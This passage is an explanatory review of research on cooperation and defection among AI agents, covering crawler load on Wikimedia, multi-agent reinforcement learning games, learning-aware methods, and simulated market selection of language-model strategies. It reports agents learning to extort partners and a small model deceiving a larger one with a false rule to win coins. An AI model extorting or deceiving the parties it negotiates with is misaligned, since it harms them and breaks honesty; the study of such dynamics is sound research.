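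The clearest measurements of AI systems straining a shared resource concern crawlers, whose principals are mostly the companies collecting the data. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs gathering material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, so they generated roughly 3.4 times as much of that traffic per view as human readers did. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to data centres near them, but crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from the central servers.

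A crawler's operator has a reason to want Wikimedia's obscure pages, since they contain text that competitors may lack. The operator gets the data and Wikimedia pays for most of the extra capacity, so this harm could well persist under selection.

Some harm to others doesn't benefit the principal. Read the Docs, a site that hosts software manuals, said in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the site more than $5,000. A bug made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. Its operator didn't need the duplicates and had to handle them too, so the operator had its own reason to fix the bug once somebody pointed it out.

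Neither case shows that aggressive crawlers became more common because they were aggressive. To show that, researchers would need to know whether the companies behind them built better products with the extra data and won customers as a result. The cases do confirm that the harm can fall largely on people who have no say in which crawler a company uses.

### What users notice and what stops them switching

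An aggressive agent can benefit its user without the user noticing. If an assistant that floods the service gains an extra 0.7 per task on average, and results have a standard deviation of 5, a user would have to try about 400 tasks with it and another 400 with an assistant that doesn't flood to distinguish the gain clearly from chance. Most users will never run that comparison, but a developer testing new versions can do it in an afternoon. Small advantages from harming others are therefore likely to affect training before they affect users' choices.

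Users who can't measure results have to rely on impressions. An assistant that says it pushed its user to the front of the queue may seem better than one that waited its turn, even if both jobs finished at the same time. Market selection could then favour aggression that doesn't benefit anyone.

Switching also takes effort. If the effort of moving to a new assistant is equivalent to losing 5 units, a user who gains 0.7 per task recovers the loss after eight tasks. That would delay heavy users very little, but might stop occasional users from switching. The effort of switching protects whichever assistants are already common, so it helps considerate assistants only if they became common first. Once most people have aggressive assistants, it makes going back harder.

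A bad reputation can cancel the gains from aggression when other people are free to refuse a deal. If a ruthless negotiating agent gets 20% more from each deal, it leaves its principal worse off once more than a sixth of potential partners refuse to deal with it. But partners can avoid a particular agent only if they recognise it, and they can't do that if they can't tell whether they face a machine. In the experiment reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed about 41% of their decisions to a language model when their partners couldn't tell. Payoffs barely changed, so hidden delegation did no obvious damage in that experiment.

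Principals may also escape blame for what their agents do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments in which principals chose the human agents who would give the least to others, and the agents were punished instead of the principals. Terrucha and colleagues cite evidence that delegating to a machine makes punishment even easier to avoid. On the shared service, only the operator can hold users responsible, by linking requests to accounts and limiting each account.

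## What multi-agent reinforcement learning shows

Researchers can observe training selection much more closely than market selection. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in the same environment. Most experiments in this field use small neural networks in simple video games, so they are better evidence about what a training method rewards than about how any product behaves.

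### The gradient on cooperation

The usual starting point is *independent learning*, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

Suppose two agents meet once. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other b. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂, their expected rewards are:

- R₁ = bp₂ − cp₁
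- R₂ = bp₁ − cp₂

Independent learning changes p₁ in whichever direction raises R₁. The slope, or gradient, is

∂R₁/∂p₁ = −c

The benefit b has dropped out because what agent 1 receives depends on p₂, which agent 1 doesn't control. Each agent therefore learns to cooperate less, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that agent 1's training reward also includes agent 2's reward with a weight of s, so that agent 1 learns to raise R₁ + sR₂. The gradient becomes

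−c + sb

Agent 1 now learns to cooperate only if s exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. This is Hamilton's rule with s in place of r, except that the training designer chooses s, whereas r depends on who meets whom. For ten assistants in the public goods game, the gradient is −0.7 + 2.7s, so s must exceed about 0.26, the same threshold as for considerate users.

Cooperation declines more slowly when agents start out highly cooperative, because an agent that almost never defects has few chances to learn that defecting pays. If the standard logistic formula converts the network's output into the probability of cooperating, p, then p falls at a rate of c[p(1 − p)]². With c = 1, an agent that starts at 90% cooperation takes 13 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 99% takes 108.

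Ordinary self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, has the same problem even though all the copies change together. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each earns (b − c)p, which rises with p. But self-play credits each copy's action only with that copy's own reward, so the gradient is still −c rather than b − c.

### Dilemmas that take many steps

Real agents cooperate or defect through how they act over time, not by choosing an action labelled "cooperate" or "defect". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore studies games in which cooperation is a property of a whole *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A *sequential social dilemma* is a game of many steps in which the payoffs between cooperative and defecting policies form a social dilemma. The motive for defecting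 can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than mutual cooperation, or fear, if cooperating with a defector yields less than mutual defection.

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no points, but the remaining player can collect all the apples while the other is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for a long time. They rarely fired when apples were plentiful.

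In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. Each wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing the bonus for joint captures led the wolves to hunt together more.

Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks help agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering that is defection, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, so valuing the future wasn't enough to produce cooperation.

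Flooding a shared online service takes little skill, since a loop that retries immediately is enough. Getting around per-account limits is harder. If Gathering is a fair guide, more capable assistants might therefore cause more trouble after an operator introduces such limits than before.

### Guilt and envy as rewards

One way to change what agents learn is to make their rewards depend on how others are doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics:

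Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and each average counts players on the other side of the comparison as zero. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt.

Guilt can turn a social dilemma into a stag hunt. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1, and a guilty agent subtracts β times this gap of 4 from its payoff. Mutual cooperation earns 2, so defecting is worse for the guilty agent if 3 − 4β < 2, or β > 1/4. But guilt gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a defector, who is already ahead.

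Hughes and colleagues tested both feelings in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents came to rely on two of them for most of the cleaning, but it helped only a little in Harvest. Envy worked in Harvest even when only one agent in five was envious, because that agent fined players who took too much. But the fines cancelled much of the group's gain, and envy did not help in Cleanup.

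The guilt or envy signal stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, which suggests that it had helped agents connect an action with harm that would otherwise show up much later. The slowdown caused by an assistant's extra requests is similarly delayed.

Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if most of the population had it. Hughes and colleagues chose the formula and its weights by hand and left open whether such preferences could evolve.

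### Evolving the reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) studies that question in Cleanup and Harvest. Its experiment has two timescales and is the closest reinforcement learning has come to the multilevel selection models described earlier.

On the fast timescale, agents learn to play the game. Each agent's training reward is its score (apples minus fines) plus an internal reward. A tiny neural network, the *reward network*, calculates the internal reward from how many points all five players have recently earned. It therefore plays the same role as s in the gradient, but more flexibly.

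On the slow timescale, selection changes the reward networks. The program copies the more successful networks, as measured by points in the game rather than internal reward, and makes small random changes to the copies. A reward network that makes an agent clean the river spreads only if agents that use it, or their groups, end up with more apples. Models of evolving preferences also separate the preferences that guide behavior from the payoffs that determine which preferences spread.

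Wang and colleagues ran 500 five-player games in parallel with a population of 50 agents, and formed the groups in two ways. *Random matching* drew five agents at random. *Assortative matching* ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbours in the ranking. The researchers measured cooperation in Cleanup by how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest by how far its score fell below the group's average.

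The experiments also compared three reward-network arrangements. In the first, agents had no reward network. In the second, each agent had its own, which was selected based on that agent's score. In the third, all five players in a game used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. Each player's policy was still selected based on its own score, but the shared reward network was selected based on the group's total score.

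| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Almost no apples in Cleanup; about 400 in Harvest, as when everyone picks as fast as possible |
| None | Assortative | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One for each agent | Assortative | Very high scores in both games |
| Shared by the group | Random | About as high as with assortative matching |

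(These results use reward networks that respond to points already earned. Networks that responded to the points players were expecting did worse and were less stable.)

Random matching with individual reward networks failed because it didn't group cooperators together more often than chance. Selection therefore favored the groupmates who ate the apples over the agent that cleaned the river.

Assortative matching failed without reward networks, which is more surprising because cooperators were meeting cooperators. It probably failed because agents still learned only from the apples they collected themselves. Within each game, the gradient still pointed towards defection, and learning could reduce cooperation faster than selection could increase it. Assortment helped only when selection could act on something that changed what the agents learned.

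Sharing the reward network solved the problem because all five players in a group used the same one, which removed within-group selection on reward networks. In the Price equation, the within-group covariance was zero, so only the differences between groups remained. In the hen formula, r and g were both 1. Cooperation emerged even though selection still favoured policies that earned more for themselves.

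The two games produced different reward networks. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. Harvest needed a more complicated mixture with two opposing components, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from taking too much. So a value of s chosen for one kind of dilemma might not suit another.

Wang and colleagues compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the people who follow it. For agents with rival principals, it is closer to a training rule that every developer uses. The experimenters could impose such a rule because they ran all 50 agents. They also gave every agent perfect information about the others' rewards. In a market, one developer can train agents with a selfish reward while its rivals don't. The experiment included no such agents, and the guilty agents in the earlier study would have fared badly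 against them.

### Cooperators among strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of tests that measure how well agents cope with agents they didn't train with. The researchers trained agents in 21 games for two to sixteen players, then placed them among unfamiliar agents in about 85 test scenarios. The trained agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. The motivating example is a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

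Prosocial agents, which trained on the group's average reward as if s were 1, did worse overall than agents that trained on their own rewards. In some games the prosocial agents had met only other cooperators in training, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors took advantage of them. Part of the gap arose because an agent can't easily tell which of its actions earned a reward that everybody shares, and some agents learn to do very little.

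In the Melting Pot version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random. The unfamiliar agents in the game also usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents. Melting Pot can measure an agent's effect on other players separately from the agent's own score, which few tests of AI assistants do.

### Learning about the other's learning

An agent could avoid being exploited by cooperating only with partners that also cooperate. Independent learners seldom learn this strategy, because each treats its partner's behaviour as fixed even though the partner is also learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for the partner's learning.

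Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 would make next if it were an independent learner. For small steps, agent 1 moves in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and η is the size of agent 2's learning step. The first term is the one used in independent learning. The second term multiplies how much agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return by how much agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 learns.

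In a single meeting the added term is zero, because agent 2's gradient is −c whatever agent 1 does. LOLA agents therefore defect too. In repeated meetings, agent 1 can make it worthwhile for agent 2 to cooperate. Suppose agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by q after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected, and the two meet again with probability w. If agent 2 cooperates at a constant rate, its gradient becomes wqb − c. With w = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, agent 2 learns to cooperate once q exceeds 0.37. A LOLA agent takes this effect into account, so it has a reason to reciprocate.

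Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earned −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, which means they defected almost all the time. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their behaviour matched tit-for-tat.

In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against an independent learner, which earned −1.54. Two independent learners earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. LOLA did better than the independent learner against both kinds of partner, so if developers met at random and copied the more successful training method, LOLA would spread from any starting mix. The independent learner also did better against LOLA than against another independent learner.

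A practical problem with LOLA is that, in its basic form, each agent needs to know the parameters of the other's network. In the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with this information and only about 60% when they had to estimate it. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. *COLA* (2022) also points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because it assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

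### Extortion, and why variety helps

Later methods did not require access to a partner's internals. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave agents a memory that spans many games, so that they can watch their partners learn between games and discover from experience how to influence them.

Against independent learners, these agents learned extortion. Suppose an agent responds to cooperation by cooperating 40% of the time, and never cooperates after a defection. If meetings continue almost indefinitely, its partner's gradient is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the partner learns to cooperate every time. The partner then earns 0.2 per round, while the extorter earns 2.6. Program equilibrium allowed the same unequal split between agents that could read each other's code.

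Learning-aware agents escaped mutual defection only in groups that also contained independent learners. Playing against independent learners taught them that their behaviour could change a partner's. Playing against one another moved them from extortion to fair cooperation, because each was rewarding the other for cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues found similar behaviour in a two-player version of Cleanup, where learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by older methods.

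In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without any special method to account for how other agents learn. The agents were sequence models, networks that choose each action based on everything that has happened so far in the game. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a simple strategy chosen at random, without being told which. To do well, it had to work out what kind of partner it had from that partner's moves and adapt within the game.

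This ability to adapt made the agents vulnerable to extortion, and when they tried to extort each other, they again ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game what kind of partner they faced, since they then had no need to adapt.

That last result can be reconciled with the argument that lasting names help cooperation. A name lets an agent look up what a partner has done, whereas these labels revealed the partner's type before it had done anything. When an agent already knows its partner's type, the partner has less to gain by trying to change the agent's behaviour.

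*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that letting agents choose their partners promotes cooperation under two well-known selection rules. However, a population that starts out uncooperative can become cooperative only if its members differ.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

Unlike the networks in these experiments, which started with no knowledge, language models start with habits from human text and earlier training, and often cooperate without further encouragement. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive independent learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each against a copy of itself, in three two-player games. All of them ended up playing greedily, as the gradient for self-play predicts.

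In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players talk and divide some coins in each round. The coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more, so the players have to tell each other their hands to find out. Over many rounds, both do best if they are honest and always give the coins to whoever values them more. Models trained on their own rewards reported their hands honestly but then demanded all the coins.

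Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, which sets s to 1, and used a method called Advantage Alignment. An *advantage* is how much better an action turned out than the average result. Under Advantage Alignment, the weight on the partner's advantage depends on the agent's own recent advantages and has the same sign as they do. In effect, s rises when a partner treats the agent well and falls below zero when it doesn't.

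The table shows what each type of model earned per round on average.

| Trained on | Against greedy models | Against sum-of-rewards models | Against Advantage Alignment models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Sum of rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Putting these averages into the replicator equation shows which models would spread if users copied the highest earners. Greedy models always displace sum-of-rewards models, although their advantage is tiny while they are rare. Once Advantage Alignment models make up about 10% of the population, they displace greedy ones. Concern for others can therefore survive in this game only if it is conditional.

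In the same study, a small Qwen model learned to exploit a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn during training. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more of the coins, and the larger model, set to reason only briefly, accepted this. Models from late 2026 may well reject such a claim. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a new model against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate.

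These results are promising but fragile. Two of eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down during training. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which rival developers would have little reason to share. So far, learning-aware methods have mostly produced cooperation between two players who meet repeatedly, and none of these studies shows it among thousands of anonymous agents on one service.

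### How far this applies to deployed assistants

Developers train assistants mostly on people's ratings or on whether a task succeeded, and seldom against agents that work for rival users. Piche and colleagues write that current systems learn from a single-agent perspective, in which other agents are a fixed part of the environment. The experiments are therefore a poor description of how today's assistants acquired their behaviour, but a better guide to what might happen if developers began training assistants on their results against one another.

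Single-agent training makes an assistant more aggressive if aggression helps in the practice tasks, but most tasks, such as fixing a bug or summarising a report, give it no opportunity to take anything from other users. Its behaviour on a crowded service then depends on how it generalises from human text, its other training and its instructions. As a result, today's assistants may be more considerate than the agents in the games. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed a fair share without being trained to do so.

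A rater who sees only one user's result can't mark an assistant down for delaying other users' results, so s is zero for any harm the rater doesn't see. Adding a penalty for that harm to the training score would raise s. Contracts that reward agents for restraint could have a similar effect without changing any agent's concern for others.

A developer whose agents often meet their own copies may still have a reason to train them to cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, such training benefits the developer's users as a group if copies make up more than a third of its agents' partners. Meta accounts for 59% of agents' web requests, and its agents would pass that threshold if copies made up the same share of their partners.

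The work on extortion suggests a different risk, which is that a negotiating assistant trained hard against partners that adapt might learn to extort them without being asked to. Both people and deployed models can adapt to a partner within a conversation, even though a model's weights stay fixed for weeks or months. It is unknown whether language models would learn extortion from realistic tasks.

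One experiment could narrow the gap between the games and the products. Researchers would take a single open-weight language model and train several versions to complete tasks on a simulated service with limited capacity:

| Version | Training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A | None beyond the released model | How considerate is the model to begin with? |
| B | Alone on the service, scored on its own user's waiting time | Does ordinary single-agent training make it more aggressive? |
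| C | Alongside copies of itself, with the same score | Does training against other agents make it worse? |
| D | Alongside a varied mix of other models and simple programs, with the same score | Does variety among partners help, as it did for Weis and colleagues? |

They would then place every version on a different service among unfamiliar agents, as in Melting Pot, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as a small minority. They would record waiting times for the model's own users, other agents' users, and people who use the service without an agent.

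If version B sent more requests than version A, developers' current training methods would already create the pressure seen in the games. If only C and D sent more, the danger would come mainly from a kind of training that is still uncommon. Researchers could also repeat C and D with some weight on other users' waiting times. In groups of ten with payoffs like those of the public goods game, a weight of 0.2 should make little difference and a weight of 0.35 should produce restraint. In another repetition, they could replace waiting times with users' ratings of the assistant to test whether users notice enough of the harm to discourage it.

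## Language-model agents under simulated selection

Researchers can simulate market selection by letting a program decide which language-model agents survive and which ones new agents copy. These experiments are inexpensive, and researchers can record every agent's instructions and earnings. But when a population becomes less cooperative, the cause can be hard to identify. Cooperators may have earned less, the models that write new strategies may tend to make them harsher, or a harsh model may have spread for reasons unrelated to its harshness.

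### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind with three models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o). Twelve agents, all using the same model, start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each round, one agent in the pair can give units to the other, which receives twice as many. If every agent always gave everything, the average holding would grow from 10 units to 30,720.

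Agents take turns as donor and recipient, and the pairings prevent them from repaying each other directly. An agent can therefore benefit from being generous only through its reputation. A donor sees what share of units the recipient gave away when it was last a donor, and what the agent who received that gift had given before, going back at most three rounds.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions. In this experiment, fitness is final wealth, and written strategies spread with small changes each time.

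Over ten generations, Claude agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five, and in several Gemini runs cooperation rose before collapsing. Claude's results may have depended on how generous the first generation was. It gave away 50–54% on average in the three runs where cooperation rose, but 44% and 47% in the other two. This is consistent with a tipping point, although five runs are too few to establish one.

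Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting donors give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised the average wealth of Claude agents, who used it in less than 0.1% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters, and their average wealth fell.

It is unclear how much of the change in donations came from selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This could be *mutation bias*, a tendency for changes during copying to go in one direction.

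The Price equation can separate the two effects. The version used earlier assumed that copies behave like their originals. Without that assumption, it has another term:

W Δp = Cov(w, z) + average of wδ

Here z is the share an agent gives away, p is the average of z, w is the number of agents it leaves in the next generation (itself included), and W is the average of w. The new symbol, δ, is the average difference between the share those agents give away and the share the original agent gave away.

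Suppose the twelve agents give 50% on average, the six survivors give 48%, and the six new agents give 56%. The next generation gives 52% on average. Selection lowered the average by 2 percentage points, but rewriting raised it by 4, so generosity rose overall. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing for such a bias by placing new strategies in a fixed population, but leave this to later work.

### Repeated games in pairs

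Rewriting cannot bias the results if the models write all their strategies in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each of three prompt styles. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

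A population has 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Every player meets every other for 1,000 rounds, using a strategy drawn at random from those that match its attitude. The program then picks a player to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random player. This repeats until only one attitude is left. Biologists call this procedure a Moran process.

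When each attitude started with four players, the aggressive attitude took over in 4–19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. Aggressive players usually beat their opponents but did badly overall. With ChatGPT-4o's basic prompt, an aggressive player averaged 2.09 per round and its cooperative opponent 1.55, but two cooperative players averaged 3.00 each when they played each other. Keeping the winner of each match would therefore favour aggression, as in the two-player public goods game.

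The outcome also depends on the starting mix. In the balanced population, a player's average payoffs from its 11 matches total 27.2 if it is cooperative and 22.8 if it is aggressive. If eight of the 12 players start out aggressive, both totals are 21.4, so neither attitude has an advantage at first. From that start, the aggressive attitude took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. With the other five combinations of model and prompt, it took over in only 35–50% of runs.

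The aggressive attitude did better when agents' moves were subject to error. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, it took over in 15–37% of balanced runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make it harder to tell exploitation from an accident, which weakens the case for retaliating.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In balanced populations without errors, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude did in the other two. Neutral strategies also mostly cooperated, so the share of aggressive takeovers is more informative, and it was between 2% and 27%, below chance in every combination. With both an aggressive majority and errors, it rose to 52–77%, compared with 67% expected by chance.

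When Zúñiga Bolívar asked the models to criticise and improve their own strategies, aggressive strategies became more competitive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they earned about 60% as much as cooperative ones under the basic prompt and 91% as much after this revision. The advantage of cooperation in these games therefore depends partly on models being bad at writing aggressive strategies. The figures come from one set of strategies per model and prompt, and another set might have done better or worse.

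### Five hundred users copying one another

Many anonymous assistants affect one another at once on a shared online service, a situation that pairs model poorly. In their 2026 experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants played in groups of four or 64. Each assistant ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and had either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. The models wrote 512 strategies in advance for each combination of model, attitude and game. A strategy could respond to how many others cooperated in the last round, but not to who they were.

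The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. One was the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, and another was the threshold game, which Willis and colleagues call a collective risk dilemma. In the third, players harvest a common stock that grows back, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. A full stock recovers completely after each harvest if everyone cooperates, but a single round in which everyone defects depletes it permanently.

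In each generation, every user plays at least four games in random groups. Fitness is the user's total payoff, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each user then looks at one random other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

P(copy) = 1 / [1 + e^(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))]

The number β sets the strength of selection and is 1 in the main experiment. At that value, a user copies someone with the same payoff half the time and someone with the largest possible advantage only 73% of the time, so the rule allows for a lot of poor judgement. Even so, a constant payoff gap of only 0.1 would take the better-paid of two variants from 10% of users to 90% in about 90 generations, and each simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

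In each generation, a user also has a 0.25% chance of randomly switching to another model and the same chance of switching attitude. Attitude switches are equally likely in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be Collective on average.

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get and 100% at the highest.

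| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

The 23% score in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. Contributing nothing scores above zero because the worst outcome is to miss the threshold by one contribution, which wastes all the others.

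Varying the strength of selection, β, gives good evidence that selection caused the decline of Collective users in large groups. With β at a quarter of its main value, they made up 23–36% of the population, depending on the game. With β four times as high, they made up 3–6%. Random switching pulls the share towards 50%, so it can't explain a decline that gets steeper as selection gets stronger.

The labels are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Gemini's Selfish strategies were more willing than the others to open with cooperation, and groups made up entirely of them still did well in the public goods game. In groups of four sharing a common stock, raising β from 1 to 4 cut the share of Collective users from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. At β = 4, 87% of the population used Gemini's Selfish variant, which managed the stock well in small groups.

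In large groups, selection mostly favoured less cooperative variants. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish attitude ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. When Willis and colleagues had groups made up only of that variant play the public goods game, it defected almost all the time.

### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users are Collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of Collective users, whereas a group of 64 almost never does. Small groups therefore vary more in their share of Collective users, which gives selection between groups a stronger effect.

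Other differences between the group sizes probably mattered too. In the public goods game, an agent gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Defection is also easier to discourage in small groups.

Suppose three agents cooperate only as long as everyone else did in the previous round. A fourth agent that always cooperates earns 2 per round, or 40 over the 20-round game. If it always defects, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5. Now suppose 63 agents cooperate as long as at least half the others do. A 64th agent that always defects never triggers retaliation and earns about 59, compared with 40 for cooperating.

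Many of the models' strategies tolerated some defection. In groups of four, the typical Collective strategy from Claude or GPT-5.4 Mini was close to a rule of cooperating if at least one of the other three had cooperated. Gemini's was closer to requiring cooperation from all three.

A check by Willis and colleagues suggests that such responses mattered more than lucky groupings. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four should have largely averaged out each user's luck with partners, but the share of Collective users in groups of four barely changed, at 40%, 19% and 54% in the three games.

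This also helps reconcile these results with the cooperative ones from pairs. GPT-5.4 Mini was used in both experiments. Its aggressive strategies took over only 2–12% of balanced populations when agents met in pairs, but its Selfish strategies dominated two of the three games in groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether population size or the selection method explains the difference. Population size can't be the whole explanation, because Willis and colleagues had 512 users in both conditions and got much better results in groups of four.

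A more likely reason is that an agent in a pair can stop cooperating with the one partner that exploited it, and has up to 1,000 rounds to do so. In a group of 64, an agent sees only a total, and any retaliation also hurts cooperators. Other differences between the experiments could also matter, though less directly. In the balanced pairwise populations, two-thirds of the players started with a cooperative or neutral attitude, and an attitude that died out never came back.

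Willis and colleagues describe their results as indicating risks rather than predicting outcomes. The simulation shows where imitation leads, but not how long the process would take in a real market. Its agents have two possible actions, can't communicate, and never revise their programs during play. Its users see one another's payoffs accurately, which real users of a shared service could rarely do. The models ran at a low reasoning setting to save money, and more careful strategies might behave differently in either direction.

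### Paying for one trait and getting another

In all these games, the models had information about the payoffs and could plan for them. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They simulated markets of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They had no memory, no feedback and no information that money was involved.

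Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no penalty for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token, or short piece of text, that the agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, but was not told what the market rewarded.

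The original prompts were unprofitable in both markets. Agents with these prompts answered correctly 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so they lost over 200 units per round on average and could typically last about five rounds before going bankrupt. The table shows how the populations changed between the first and last rounds, averaged over ten runs. In the market without selection, two random agents left each round and their replacements copied random survivors.

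| Market | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

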